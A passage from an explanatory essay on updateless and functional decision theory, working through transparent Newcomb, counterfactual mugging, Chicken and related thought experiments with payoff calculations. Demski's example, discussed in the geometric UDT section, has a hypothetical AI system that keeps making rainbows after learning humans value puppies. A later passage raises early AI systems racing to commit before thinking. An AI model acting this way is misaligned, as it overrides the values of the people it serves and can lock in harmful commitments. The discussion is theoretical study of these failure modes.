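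Despite the name, an updateless agent needs its observation at step 4, and it knows that B is full. If a bystander offered an unexpected side bet on the contents of B, the agent would bet that B is full, because the best policy is to bet that way when it sees a full box. It ignores the observation only at steps 2 and 3, where histories with an empty B keep their prior weight.

### Dai's two versions

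Dai asks the reader to imagine being S, an AI's decision algorithm. S can read its own source code. It receives an input X, which contains all its memories and observations, and must return an output Y. Dai treats the world as a program that runs S, possibly in several places. In the transparent problem, the world program would run S on the input "B full" to make the prediction, fill B accordingly with a small chance of error, and then run S again on whatever the boxes show. S's output for "B full" therefore determines both the prediction and what S does if it sees that B is full.

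The algorithm can't always deduce what would follow from an output, so Dai gives it a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that assigns probabilities to the possible consequences. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the first version, UDT1, as

EU(Y, on input X) = sum over E of M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Here E is a history of how the world's programs run, and M is the probability that the mathematical intuition gives to E if the algorithm returns Y on X. The formula doesn't delete histories that conflict with X. Programs that never run S on X and don't logically depend on its answer contribute equally to every output, so they don't affect the choice.

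On the input "B full", UDT1 values one-boxing at between $990,000 and $990,010, and two-boxing at between $10,010 and $11,000. The exact values depend on what the algorithm expects itself to do on seeing B empty, but it takes only B in every case.

Choosing one output at a time can go wrong in other problems. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and can ask for $10 or $20. A simulation determines what the agent would have asked for if the coin had landed the other way, and the agent gets nothing if the two answers differ. Suppose the coin lands heads, and the agent thinks it would have asked for $20 on tails with probability p. Asking for $20 is then worth 20p, and asking for $10 is worth 10(1 − p), so the agent asks for $10 if p is below 1/3. It would reason the same way on tails, so it is right to expect that it would have asked for $10.

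Dai's later version, UDT1.1, evaluates whole maps from inputs to outputs. In McAllister's notation, the algorithm finds the map f with the highest value of

EU(f) = sum over E of M(f, E) × U(E)

and returns f(X). It compares asking for $20 on both tosses (worth $20), asking for $10 on both (worth $10) and the two mixed maps (worth nothing), so it always asks for $20. The improvement is clearer still if the agent is paid only when its two answers differ. An agent that expects to answer alike on heads and tails can't find the solution by considering one answer at a time, but it can pick a map that gives different answers.

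The distinction doesn't matter for the glass boxes under Drescher's fill rule, but it does with Meacham's stingy predictor, which fills B only if it predicts that the agent would one-box whatever it saw. Suppose a UDT1 agent believes it would two-box on seeing B empty. One-boxing on seeing B full then wouldn't get B filled, so the agent two-boxes. If it believes it would two-box on seeing B full, it also two-boxes on seeing B empty. Each belief leads to a choice that makes the other belief true, and the agent's expected payoff is $11,000. The agent would avoid this if its mathematical intuition linked the two outputs in the right way, but UDT1 doesn't guarantee that. UDT1.1 compares the maps directly and always takes one box, for an expected $990,000.

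### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham arrived at a similar theory from a different direction. He wanted a counterexample to the idea that every decision theory leads agents to disaster if they can't bind themselves. His cohesive decision theory tells an agent to perform the act that belongs to the comprehensive strategy with the highest cohesive expected utility:

CoEU(CS) = sum over worlds w of ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

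Here ic is the agent's initial credences, iu is its initial utilities, and CS is the proposition that it acts according to the strategy. The colon is the same placeholder as in Meacham's formula for EDT and CDT, so the theory has an evidential form, which conditions on CS, and a causal form, which uses the supposition that the agent brings CS about.

Meacham says that the evidential form recommends one-boxing in the transparent problem, but he does not say this of the causal form. The causal form's recommendation depends on the agent's initial credence that the prediction is still to come, as Greene pointed out for the opaque problem.

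A second formula is for agents that no longer know their initial credences. The agent uses its present utilities to calculate a strategy's value under each set of initial credences it might have had, then averages those values, weighting each by how likely it now thinks that set is. The recommendation therefore depends only on the agent's present state of mind and options, as it does in EDT and CDT.

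Several people complained to Meacham that an agent should do what seems reasonable by its current credences, not its initial ones. He replies that the complaint begs the question if "reasonable" means whatever standard decision theory prescribes. If it means whatever cohesive decision theory prescribes, the agent already does what is reasonable by its current credences, because strategies take those credences as an input. This reply shows that the theory is coherent, but it doesn't explain why an agent should care about worlds it has ruled out.

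Meacham judges a decision theory by whether its prescriptions are intuitively correct, and by that test the transparent-box case doesn't support his theory. He lists one-boxing in that case among the counterintuitive consequences of the theory's evidential form, alongside sending the alcoholic to the bar. He favors the theory because of other cases, such as Satan's apple.

Cohesive decision theory is closer to UDT1.1 than to UDT1 because it compares whole strategies. It differs from both in what the agent supposes. Meacham's agent supposes that it, a particular agent, follows a strategy. Dai's agent supposes that a program implements a certain map, which has consequences wherever that program or an equivalent one runs. If a copy of the agent faces a choice in another city, Dai's theory automatically includes the effects of the copy's act. Cohesive decision theory includes them only in its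 evidential form, and only if the initial credences treat the agent's behaviour as evidence about the copy's. Meacham also sketches a global version that chooses strategies for every possible agent at once, not just for the agent and its copies.

Meacham also works with ordinary probabilities over possible worlds and leaves aside how an agent could be uncertain about what its own program will return. For Dai this uncertainty is unavoidable, and the mathematical intuition has to handle it. A smaller difference is that Meacham's strategies depend on the agent's credences, utilities and options, whereas Dai's maps depend on the raw input. Only Dai's maps can therefore assign different acts to two inputs that leave the agent with the same credences, utilities and options.

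### Building such an agent

The first obstacle to running the updateless rule on a computer is the number of policies. An agent that makes ten yes-or-no observations before choosing between two acts can have 1,024 different experiences, so it has 2 to the power of 1,024 policies to compare, a number with more than 300 digits, whereas an agent that conditions on what it has seen has to compare only two acts. Dai describes an exhaustive search only for simplicity, and suggests for the urn that an agent could try many random policies and keep one that scores well. Some later work looks for environments in which the search splits into many small searches, as it does completely when the agreement result holds.

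A harder obstacle is the mathematical intuition, which Dai left as an open problem. An agent can learn too much by calculating, as well as by looking. Dai (2019), in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, describes two UDT agents that play a Prisoner's Dilemma once, where B has vastly more time to compute than A. While B works out the consequences of its own move, it is likely to simulate A and so discover A's move. A's move then seems to B to be settled whatever B does, which gives B a reason to defect. B is now in much the same position as an agent looking at a full box, although it has observed nothing. An updateless agent therefore needs a way to tell which results of its own calculations to set aside.

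Limited computing power may also be part of the case for updatelessness. Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, considers an agent that makes commitments retroactively, as if it had made them around the time it came into existence. It could have made them then, but no real agent has the computing power to think through every useful commitment at the start. On this view, the updateless rule lets an agent that first learns of the predictor when it is already facing the boxes make a commitment it had no chance to consider earlier. This explains why a designer might want the rule, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that hypothetical plans bind an agent.

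### Infra-Bayesian agents

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 as a theory of agents in worlds too complex for them to describe fully. When an agent has no grounds for assigning probabilities, it keeps a set of hypotheses and judges each policy by its lowest expected payoff across them.

Judging by the worst case can make an agent inconsistent over time even without a predictor. Lim and Park note that an agent that has several priors and updates each separately may no longer want to follow the rule it ranked highest in advance. Infra-Bayesian agents therefore update differently. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that the agent restricts each hypothesis to what it has observed, but adds a fixed offset equal to the expected payoff of everything the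 observation ruled out.

The table applies this to an agent that has just seen a full box, before any rescaling.

| Policy | From histories with B full | Offset from histories with B empty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-box only on seeing B full | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 | 0.01 × $1,000 = $10 | $990,010 |
| always two-box | 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010 | 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 | $11,000 |

The totals are the same as before the agent looked, so it still prefers to one-box. The agent then rescales its values, much as conditioning makes probabilities add up to 1 again. If it rescaled the two rows separately, it would again be comparing $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and would take both boxes, so the offset helps only if the agent compares policies on a common scale.

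An infra-Bayesian agent can also treat the prediction itself as something it has no probabilities for, and discard any prediction that its policy might visibly contradict. With transparent boxes, this works only if there is some noise in how B is filled. Suppose the agent would one-box on seeing B full, but the predictor expects two-boxing and never makes a mistake in filling the box. B would be empty, so the agent would never see it full and could not contradict the prediction. The worst case for one-boxing would then be $1,000, the same as for two-boxing, and the agent would have no reason to leave the thousand. But if B is full 1% of the time even when the predictor expects two-boxing, the agent might contradict that prediction and can therefore discard it. One-boxing is then worth $990,010 again. An opaque box needs no such noise, because the agent can contradict the prediction whatever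 is in the box.

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent and tried it on an opaque Newcomb problem. The transparent box held $1, and the opaque one held $10 if the predictor expected one-boxing. The agent chose a probability p of one-boxing. A predictor with accuracy α, between 0.5 and 1, read this policy and predicted one-boxing with probability

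p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)

Going from never one-boxing to always one-boxing then changes the expected reward by 10 × (2α − 1) − 1, which is positive when the accuracy α is above 0.55. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent one-boxed when α was above 0.55 and two-boxed when it was below.

This is more a check that the program works than a discovery about the problem. The researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it only had to find the best value of p. Because the box was opaque, the agent saw nothing relevant before it chose, so the offset didn't affect the result. A test with a transparent box would have to include the update.

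### What ordinary learners do

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour brings reward. A value-based learner estimates the reward for each act in each situation and comes to prefer the acts with the highest estimates. Aryal and colleagues report a 2021 result by James Bell and three co-authors about environments that respond to the learner's policy as well as its acts. In these environments, value-based learners can converge only to ratifiable policies and may never reach the best policy. A policy is ratifiable if an agent that follows it, and takes the environment's response to that policy as given, has no reason to act differently.

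One-boxing on seeing B full is not ratifiable. Suppose a value-based learner faces the glass boxes repeatedly, with a predictor that reads its current policy each time. Whenever the learner sees a full box, one-boxing brings $1,000,000 and two-boxing brings $1,001,000. The learner comes to favour two-boxing, the predictor foresees this, and full boxes become rare. The learner's average reward falls towards $11,000, but its estimates never attribute the fall to two-boxing, because taking both boxes still brings more whenever B is full.

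The learner also comes to two-box when the box is opaque if the predictor reads only its policy, as in the 2026 experiment. In any given round, the box is equally likely to be full whichever act the learner tries, so two-boxing always looks slightly better. If the predictor could foresee the act itself, including random experiments, the learner would find that one-boxing goes with full boxes and would learn to one-box. That wouldn't help it with a transparent box, where it already knows what B contains. To learn to one-box in that case, it would have to follow each policy for many rounds and compare the total winnings.

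## From which prior should the agent judge?

An updateless agent needs a prior to rank policies, and that prior can determine whether it takes one box or both. The calculations so far used a prior on which box B might be empty. Suppose instead that the agent's prior already takes into account that it has seen B full. Then B is full in every history the agent considers, whatever its policy. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, so the agent takes both boxes even though it follows the updateless rule exactly.

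Only an extreme prior has this effect. Suppose an agent gives probability r to B being full whatever its policy is, perhaps because someone fills the boxes for everybody, and otherwise expects the usual predictor. Compared with always two-boxing, the policy of one-boxing only on seeing B full gains (1 − r) × $979,010 and loses r × $1,000, so it is better unless r is above about 99.9%. An updateless agent can therefore seriously doubt the predictor and still one-box, as long as it doesn't start out certain that B is full.

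Meacham describes an agent whose initial credences already encode what the boxes hold. Box B, meant for the million, is empty, and the agent takes both boxes even if it can bind itself. It also takes both if its initial credences put a million in B. Meacham's own cohesive decision theory then recommends two-boxing, because it ranks strategies by those credences.

One could object that such an agent still has poor prospects given the real chances. If the predictor uses a chance process that succeeds 99.9% of the time, a dedicated one-boxer can expect to do far better. Meacham replies that if the agent doesn't know the chances, the objection depends only on its ignorance. If it does know them, the fault lies in its initial credences, which should match the chances it knows.

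This reply suggests a partial answer to which prior the agent should use. A prior that assigns probability 1 to B being full conflicts with knowing that B had only a 1% chance of being full for agents that would two-box. But chances change over time, and once the predictor has filled B, the chance that it is full is 1, so we still need to specify which moment's chances the prior should match.

### Paying for a coin that has already landed

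An updateless agent in front of the full box gives up a thousand dollars but leaves with a million. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, describes a case without that consolation. A predictor that you know to be honest and accurate has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, and the predictor asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, the predictor would have given you $10,000, but only if it expected you to pay on tails. You had no warning, and you will never meet the predictor again. By the prior, a policy of paying is worth

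0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An updateless agent therefore pays, and gets nothing for its money.

One reader of Nesov's essay suggested an everyday parallel. While you are out, your neighbour Bob spends $100 on a lottery ticket for you, one of the last two left. The prize is $10,000, and the ticket loses. Several readers thought you should repay Bob. Others pointed out that you have a friendship with Bob to look after, and that he might have given you the prize even if you were the kind of person who wouldn't repay him. The feeling that you owe Bob is therefore weak evidence that you should pay the predictor.

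In a symmetric version, refusing to pay is much harder to defend. The predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, and gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid on the other result. People who pay always gain $9,900, while people who refuse get nothing. An agent that ignores the result it has ruled out can thus end up worse off whichever way the coin lands. But this doesn't settle Nesov's case, where those who pay on tails are $100 poorer. The full box is like Nesov's case in that leaving the thousand brings no benefit in the actual world.

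Even an updateless agent should pay only if nothing else in its prior outweighs the $4,950. Nesov's readers imagined a second being, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the first. If the second being turns up with probability p and the first with probability 1 − p, paying is the better policy only if p is below about 33%. Some readers replied that the second being no longer matters once the first has appeared. An updateless agent can't reason this way, because it must give both beings their prior weight.

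Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, turns this into a general worry. In his example, an agent initially thought it might end up in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. The agent now knows it is on Earth, but it still takes the lizards into account when choosing its policy. The same problem could arise with the transparent boxes. If the prior gives Lizard World a probability of only 1%, a reward of $97 million there for agents that would take both boxes is enough to make the agent take both on Earth. Agents need broad priors to learn about unfamiliar worlds, and a broad prior will contain many such possibilities.

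### How long should an observation stay out of the prior?

Demski also imagines the predictor in Nesov's case coming back every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, it would have paid you $10,000 for each week in which it expected you to pay. An updateless agent keeps paying forever, since the comparison is the same every week. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth week.

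He considers a condition called Eventual Learning. At any time, the agent chooses its policy using a prior updated on its observations up to some earlier time, and that earlier time keeps moving forward without limit. The agent is updateless about what it learned recently but eventually updates on everything, so it will stop paying for the old coin toss.

Eventual Learning gives the result one-boxers want when applied to the full box, as long as the delay is long enough. The agent's prior has long included the evidence that it lives on Earth, so the lizards have no influence. It doesn't yet include the sight of the full box, so the agent leaves the thousand. If the agent could stand in front of the box until the delay had passed, it would take both boxes, and a predictor that foresaw this would probably have left B empty.

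This brings back the conflict between earlier and later choices, since the agent would want in advance to lengthen the delay. Demski has an imaginary critic raise this objection, and he replies that nobody has proved that updateless agents would keep their own decision theory either, and that an agent with a broad, ignorant prior might well rewrite itself badly. He uses Eventual Learning mainly to show that updatelessness can conflict with learning, and doesn't commit to it as a requirement of rationality.

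### When the coin is a fact of mathematics

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which is 8 and, unlike the coin, could not have come out differently. Because the digit is even, the predictor asks for $100. If it had been odd, the predictor would have given $10,000 to anyone it expected to pay if the digit were even. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit might assign a probability of 1/2 to its being odd, and paying is then worth $4,950 in expectation, as it was with the coin.

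Nesov thinks an updateless agent should treat the digit like the coin. On his account, the predictor takes the agent's program, finds where it uses the result of the calculation, substitutes the opposite result, and checks what the program does. One reader asked how this would work for a question like "What would you do if 1 were even?" So much else depends on 1 being odd that the answer seems to depend on how the predictor happens to make the substitution.

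A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* adds that the case isn't well defined if the agent checks the digit itself, because nobody can correctly verify that an odd digit is even. The problem is clearer if the predictor only tells the agent what the digit is, because anyone can then find out what the agent would do by running its program on a false report.

An agent that thinks for long enough will keep discovering mathematical facts, some of which are as informative as looking into the box. Suppose the agent has the predictor's program and all of its input. The program's output, "fill B", is then a mathematical fact. If the agent's prior includes this fact, B is full in every history, and the agent takes both boxes. If the prior includes only the fact that the program is usually right, the agent leaves the thousand. So someone has to decide which mathematical facts the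 prior may include.

One proposal is that agents should update on their calculations but not on their observations. Such an agent leaves the thousand if it sees that B is full, but takes both boxes if it first works this out from the program. Defenders accept such losses because the agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. Critics doubt that calculating and observing can be clearly separated, since reading an answer off a pocket calculator, for example, seems to be both.

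Another proposal is to use a prior that includes no mathematics. But the agent needs some mathematics to apply the updateless rule, since it has to multiply 0.99 by $1,000,000 and work out that the predictor's program is accurate. Such a prior is also hard to define. In ordinary probability theory, every logical truth has probability 1, so a prior without mathematics would also have to assign some probability to contradictory possibilities.

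*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes one attempt, made at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop. It gives each complete theory, even an inconsistent one, a "quality" equal to the probability that it satisfies a randomly chosen consistency constraint. A statement's quality is that of the highest-quality theory containing it. This method had problems with the kind of statement Nesov's predictor has to evaluate, about what the agent would do if a digit of pi were different.

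Even a workable prior of this kind would have odd results. To stay consistent with its earlier plans, the agent would have to keep paying after the digit had become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. It would in effect be making sacrifices for worlds it knows to be impossible.

### Can an agent learn everything and lose nothing?

Critics of updatelessness argue that these difficulties come from an unavoidable trade-off. An agent that lets its acts depend on a fact is better able to respond to the world as it is. But it can also lose the benefits of being predictable, as it does when it takes both boxes because it has seen that B is full. There is no general rule for which facts are worth using, and an agent has to decide this by its prior, before it has learned much.

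Learning everything first and then choosing which facts to use doesn't solve the problem. If that choice depends on what the agent has learned, the agent has already lost the strategic benefit of not updating. Otherwise, it is just following its prior.

Defenders of updatelessness reply that an updateless agent never has to avoid information. At worst, it can ignore what it learns and do what it would have done without it. The critics accept this, and they agree that an updateless agent can choose a policy that responds to most of what it learns. But they object that the policy will be bad if the prior is bad, and that the agent can't later change its mind about which facts should count.

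The defenders seem right that looking into the box can't harm an updateless agent by the standards of its own prior, but the critics also seem right that this is limited reassurance if the agent began with a poor prior. In the transparent problem we stipulate how the predictor works, so the prior is as good as it could be. Outside thought experiments, an agent has to learn whether it is dealing with a predictor at all and, if so, what kind.

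### Racing to commit first

Bad priors are especially dangerous when several agents try to predict each other. Macé, Clifton and Kollin illustrate this in *Open-minded updatelessness* with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice plays against a predictor that foresees her policy and moves first, and she sees its move before making her own. She gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if neither does.

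If Alice sees the predictor keep going, she does better at that point by swerving. But if her policy is to keep going whatever she sees, the predictor will foresee this and swerve. An updateless Alice therefore keeps going, just as she would leave the thousand after seeing the million. This may change if she thinks the predictor could be crazy and keep going whatever her policy is. If the probability of this is p, a policy of always keeping going is worth −10p and a policy of swerving when she sees the predictor keep going is worth −1, so she should keep going only if p is below 1/10.

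Suppose two such agents meet. Each thinks there is a 5% chance that the other is crazy and otherwise expects it to swerve. Each therefore expects −0.5 from keeping going and −1 from swerving, so both keep going and both get −10. They followed the updateless rule correctly, but each had false beliefs about the other.

Macé and colleagues quote an earlier essay, *The Commitment Races problem*, which argues that agents in such conflicts have a reason to commit as early as possible. In a game of chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. A driver who thinks longer about the other might learn that the other has already committed, and loses if they respond by swerving. Agents may therefore commit before they have thought enough to do it well, and Macé and colleagues worry that early advanced AI systems could do this.

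Some defenders of updatelessness think that capable agents would avoid such races. They could first try to agree on a fair joint plan, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves. If one driver had already committed to not swerving, the other could refuse to swerve often enough to make that commitment unprofitable. If both drivers have Alice's payoffs, the coin toss is worth −0.5 to each, so the second driver has to refuse just over 5% of the time. Critics reply that this works only if the agents expect it of each other and have similar ideas of fairness. An agent with a different idea of fairness might retaliate against the punishment.

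Commitment races give an agent no reason to take both transparent boxes. The predictor has no stake in what the agent does and fills B by a fixed rule, so the agent has no opponent to commit before. But commitment races do weaken the general case for updatelessness, because an updateless agent that gets the million from a known predictor may still do very badly against an opponent it has misjudged.

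### Revising the prior

Macé and colleagues propose a way for an updateless agent to correct a prior that left something out. They distinguish being uncertain about a possibility from never having thought of it. A closed-minded updateless agent sticks to its plan when it becomes aware of a new possibility. An open-minded one asks what prior it should have started with if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the policy that is best under that prior, among those consistent with its past actions.

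Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to keep going because she expects the predictor to swerve. When it keeps going, she realizes that it may be crazy. If she decides that she should have given this a probability of 1/2, then under her new prior it is worth −5 to keep going, so she swerves. A closed-minded Alice would keep going and perhaps crash.

An agent might first hear of the predictor when it is already looking at the full box. Its old prior contained no predictor, so the best policy by that prior was to take any money it saw. A closed-minded agent would follow that policy and take both boxes. An open-minded agent would probably leave the thousand, because it works out what prior it should have had if it had known about such predictors, and one-boxing is the best policy by that prior.

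This assumes that the revised prior still allows for B being empty. The agent should change its prior when it learns that someone might fill boxes in this way, but not when it sees that B is full. The distinction is harder to apply if the agent learns both things at once. The theory needs some way of separating them, because an agent whose new prior includes the fact that B is full takes both boxes.

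The revised prior must also give the predictor enough weight. Macé and colleagues leave open how to choose the new probabilities. They mention reverse Bayesianism, a popular rule that keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities but doesn't set the probability of the new one. If the only alternative is that someone fills B for everybody, the agent needs to give the predictor a probability of only about 0.1% to take one box. But if it then hears of the demon from Newcomb's Revenge and decides it should have considered the demon as likely as the predictor, it should take both boxes.

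Being open to new possibilities also makes an agent easier to exploit. In Chicken, a sane predictor can keep going to make Alice think of crazy predictors, after which she swerves. Macé and colleagues describe a variant that does not revise its policy when doing so would make it exploitable. They prefer the exploitable version because the other may follow a policy that is bad according to the agent's revised prior. Critics add that agents could race to do crazy things to change each other's priors.

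In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the originators of open-minded updatelessness says that an agent may revise its prior after reflecting on how to choose priors, not only after becoming aware of new possibilities. Demski agrees that choosing a prior is partly a normative question. A fair coin in a thought experiment has landed either heads or tails, so accuracy alone can't explain why an agent should judge by a prior that gives the two outcomes equal odds.

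### A compromise between hypotheses

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) makes a more definite proposal. It begins with an AI system that doesn't yet know whether humans value puppies or rainbows, but will find out within three seconds of being switched on. The two possibilities are equally likely. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If only the actual world counts, the best policy is to find out and then make whichever one humans value, which is worth 95 on average. Always making rainbows is worth 50.

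The result changes if humans care equally about what the system would have made in the other possible world. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if humans value rainbows and 0 if they don't, for an average of 100. Finding out what humans value and making it is still worth only 95. An updateless system therefore makes rainbows even after it learns that humans value puppies.

Demski's remedy is to treat the hypotheses about value as if they were parties to a negotiation. If the parties can't agree, the system does what an agent that updates would do. Otherwise, it looks for a policy that leaves no hypothesis worse off than this fallback, and chooses the one that maximizes

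product over hypotheses h of (value of the policy by h − value of the fallback by h)

This is John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. Always making rainbows is no longer acceptable, because it gains nothing under the puppy hypothesis.

One reader objected that if humans care equally about both worlds, the system should make rainbows, because they take fewer resources to make. Demski answered that the even odds express ignorance about what humans truly value. He prefers a policy that is sure to serve those values at least as well as learning would to one that does best on average but might ignore them completely.

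Demski thinks the same method can handle uncertainty about which prior is correct. For the transparent boxes, the fallback is to take both, and the result depends on which hypotheses have to agree. The table gives the expected payoff under each hypothesis.

| Hypotheses that must agree | Always two-box | One-box only on seeing B full | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| the predictor is 99% accurate | $11,000 | $990,010 | one-box |
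| the predictor is 99% accurate | $11,000 | $990,010 | one-box |
| and: the predictor is 60% accurate | $401,000 | $600,400 | |
| the predictor is 99% accurate | $11,000 | $990,010 | two-box |
| and: someone fills B for everybody | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | |
| the predictor is right this time | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | two-box |
| and: the predictor is wrong this time | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | |

The agent leaves the thousand only if doing so is better under every hypothesis it considers. It can still one-box when unsure how accurate the predictor is, as long as every estimate is high enough. But if one hypothesis is that someone fills B for everybody, one-boxing costs $1,000 under that hypothesis, so the agent defaults to taking both boxes, even if the hypothesis has a probability of only 1%. An ordinary updateless agent would one-box at 1%, and would take both only if the probability were above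 99.9%.

Demski acknowledges a similar weakness in that two hypotheses with exactly opposite values can block every improvement on the fallback. He also suggests giving more probable hypotheses more weight in the product, so that the result depends less on how the agent divides up its uncertainty. This doesn't help here, because even a hypothesis with very little weight can rule out a policy that would do worse than the fallback if that hypothesis were true. An agent that is sure the predictor is 99% accurate one-boxes if it treats this as a single hypothesis. The same agent two-boxes if it treats the predictor being right and the predictor being wrong as separate hypotheses, even though its beliefs about the boxes are the same.

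## Can the agent see the million and still reason that two-boxing would have left the box empty?

An updateless agent leaves the thousand because it follows the policy that did best under its prior, which allowed that box B might be empty. Drescher, and later Yudkowsky and Soares, give a reason that sounds more like everyday deliberation, which is that if the agent took both boxes, B would be empty. This seems plainly false to someone looking at the million. Whether it makes sense depends on what the agent holds fixed when it supposes that it takes both.

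### Acting for the sake of something already settled

In a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher starts with the example of raising his right hand in a deterministic universe. He defines a property P, which a past state of the universe had if the laws of physics implied that his right hand would be up a billion years later. If he would like the universe of a billion years ago to have had P, he only has to raise his hand now. Raising it doesn't change the past or cause anything in it, but he has as much choice about whether the past had P as he has about raising his hand, because he can't reasonably expect one without the other.

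Drescher thinks Newcomb's predictor uses the same relation when it examines an earlier state of the world and works out what the agent will do. In the transparent version, he would take only the million, because if he took both boxes, the earlier state would have been different, the predictor would have foreseen the act, and box B would be empty. He reasons this way even though he grants that B is full and can't change. In *Good and Real*, he calls the relation a subjunctive means-end relation, in which an act can be a means to something it doesn't cause, even something the agent already knows is true.

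The hand is an easier case than the box. Property P goes with the raised hand by definition, whereas a fallible predictor sometimes fills B for an agent that takes both boxes. Drescher also doesn't know whether the past had P until he moves, while the agent has already seen the million. If Drescher found a trustworthy record showing that the past had P, he could infer that he was about to raise his hand. But he would have a reason to raise it for the sake of P only if he thought that keeping it down would have made the record different. The argument for taking one box after seeing the million likewise depends on the claim that two-boxing would have left the box empty, and that claim still needs a defense.

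Ordinary English doesn't settle whether the agent can reason this way. Schwarz considers an agent that sees an empty box and asks what would happen if it took only that box. The natural answer is that it would get an empty box. He accepts the philosopher Terry Horgan's point that people can also hear the question in a "backtracking" way, reasoning from the supposed act to what must have come before it, especially if the predictor is very reliable. Drescher himself said that a convincing case would need a theory of the "would be-if" relation, which he hadn't presented.

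### The decision as the output of a computation

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, proposed a way to decide what should change along with the act. He starts with a causal network, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. To suppose an act in such a network, an agent sets the act directly and recalculates only its effects. Yudkowsky adds a variable for the output of the computation the agent uses to decide, with arrows to every place where that computation produces a result, including the predictor's forecast.

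The agent then chooses as though it controlled this output, as *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* puts it. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* treats the agent's present act and the predictor's past act as descendants of the output, so the agent recalculates both when it supposes a different output. No signal has to travel back in time.

If we apply the same rule to the glass boxes, the agent can accept that B is full and still reason that B would have been empty had it two-boxed. What the agent sees depends on what the predictor did, so the sight of the million is also a descendant of the agent's output and changes when the agent supposes a different output. In counterfactual mugging, the coin toss is not a descendant of the agent's output, so an agent following this rule would keep the coin at tails while it considered its options and would see no benefit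 in paying, whereas an updateless agent pays.

FDT grew out of the timeless theory. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems "subjunctively depend" on a function if both compute it. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 when someone adds 6288 and 1048, though neither affects the other. If both happen to be pink, their colours have no such connection. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent is like the second calculator. The lesion in the Smoking Lesion is more like the colour, because it doesn't depend on the output of the agent's decision procedure. A follower of FDT therefore one-boxes and smokes.

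Soares has since denied, in *Notes on Can you control the past*, that he personally controls the past. A person with all their memories exists only once, but their way of deciding a simple problem may also exist in the predictor's model. Soares thinks box B is full because of what that procedure returns.

### How a follower of FDT calculates

The formulas for CDT and FDT look alike:

CDT: choose the act a that maximizes E(V | do(act = a), observation = x)

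FDT: choose the act a that maximizes E(V | do(output on x = a))

V is the payoff and E is its expected value. The operator "do", from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets a variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything that depends on it, and leaves the rest unchanged. CDT uses it to set the agent's physical act, while FDT uses it to set the output that the agent's procedure returns when run on the agent's probabilities, its diagram of what depends on what, and its observation x. The agent's model therefore contains a variable for the result of the calculation the agent is doing. This isn't a problem, because the agent can refer to the variable without knowing its value.

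In Yudkowsky and Soares's diagram for the transparent problem, the output on "full" and the predictor's accuracy determine the prediction, and the prediction determines whether B is full. If B is full, the output on "full" controls the agent's act. If B is empty, the output on "empty" controls it. An agent that sees the million then calculates as follows:

1. It sees that B is full, so the variable it will set is its output on "full".
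2. It sets this output to taking only B. With probability 0.99, the predictor is right, B is full, and the agent gets $1,000,000. With probability 0.01, the predictor is wrong and B is empty. If q is the probability that the agent would take both boxes on seeing B empty, it gets $1,000 × q on average in that case. The total is $990,000 + $10 × q.
3. It sets the output to taking both. With probability 0.99, B is empty and the agent gets $1,000 × q on average. With probability 0.01, B is full and it gets $1,001,000. The total is $10,010 + $990 × q.
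4. Taking only B is worth at least $990,000 and taking both at most $11,000, whatever q is, so it takes only B.

When q = 1, these values equal those the updateless rule gives to the policies of one-boxing only on seeing a full box and always two-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent compares whole policies and needs no q, but they say the difference doesn't matter for the problems in their paper.

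The observation matters only in step 1, where it determines which output the agent chooses. Steps 2 and 3 use the probabilities from before the agent looked, so B may still be empty in them. Yudkowsky and Soares's displayed formula for this case includes the condition that the agent sees a full box, but their calculation leaves it out, as it must. If the agent kept the condition while supposing that it takes both boxes, only the cases in which the predictor was wrong would remain. Two-boxing would then be worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, and an FDT agent would take both boxes.

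Step 3 is odd because the agent is assessing the act of taking two full boxes, but in 99% of what it imagines, it finds B empty and never performs that act. Schwarz notes that this makes it hard to read FDT as a theory about what would happen if the agent acted in a certain way, since it is trivially true that if the agent took two full boxes, it would take two full boxes. He suggests that defenders of FDT should speak only of what would happen if FDT recommended the act. That seems an improvement, but it makes the theory's reason for leaving the thousand less like everyday deliberation.

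### Keeping or forgetting what the agent has seen

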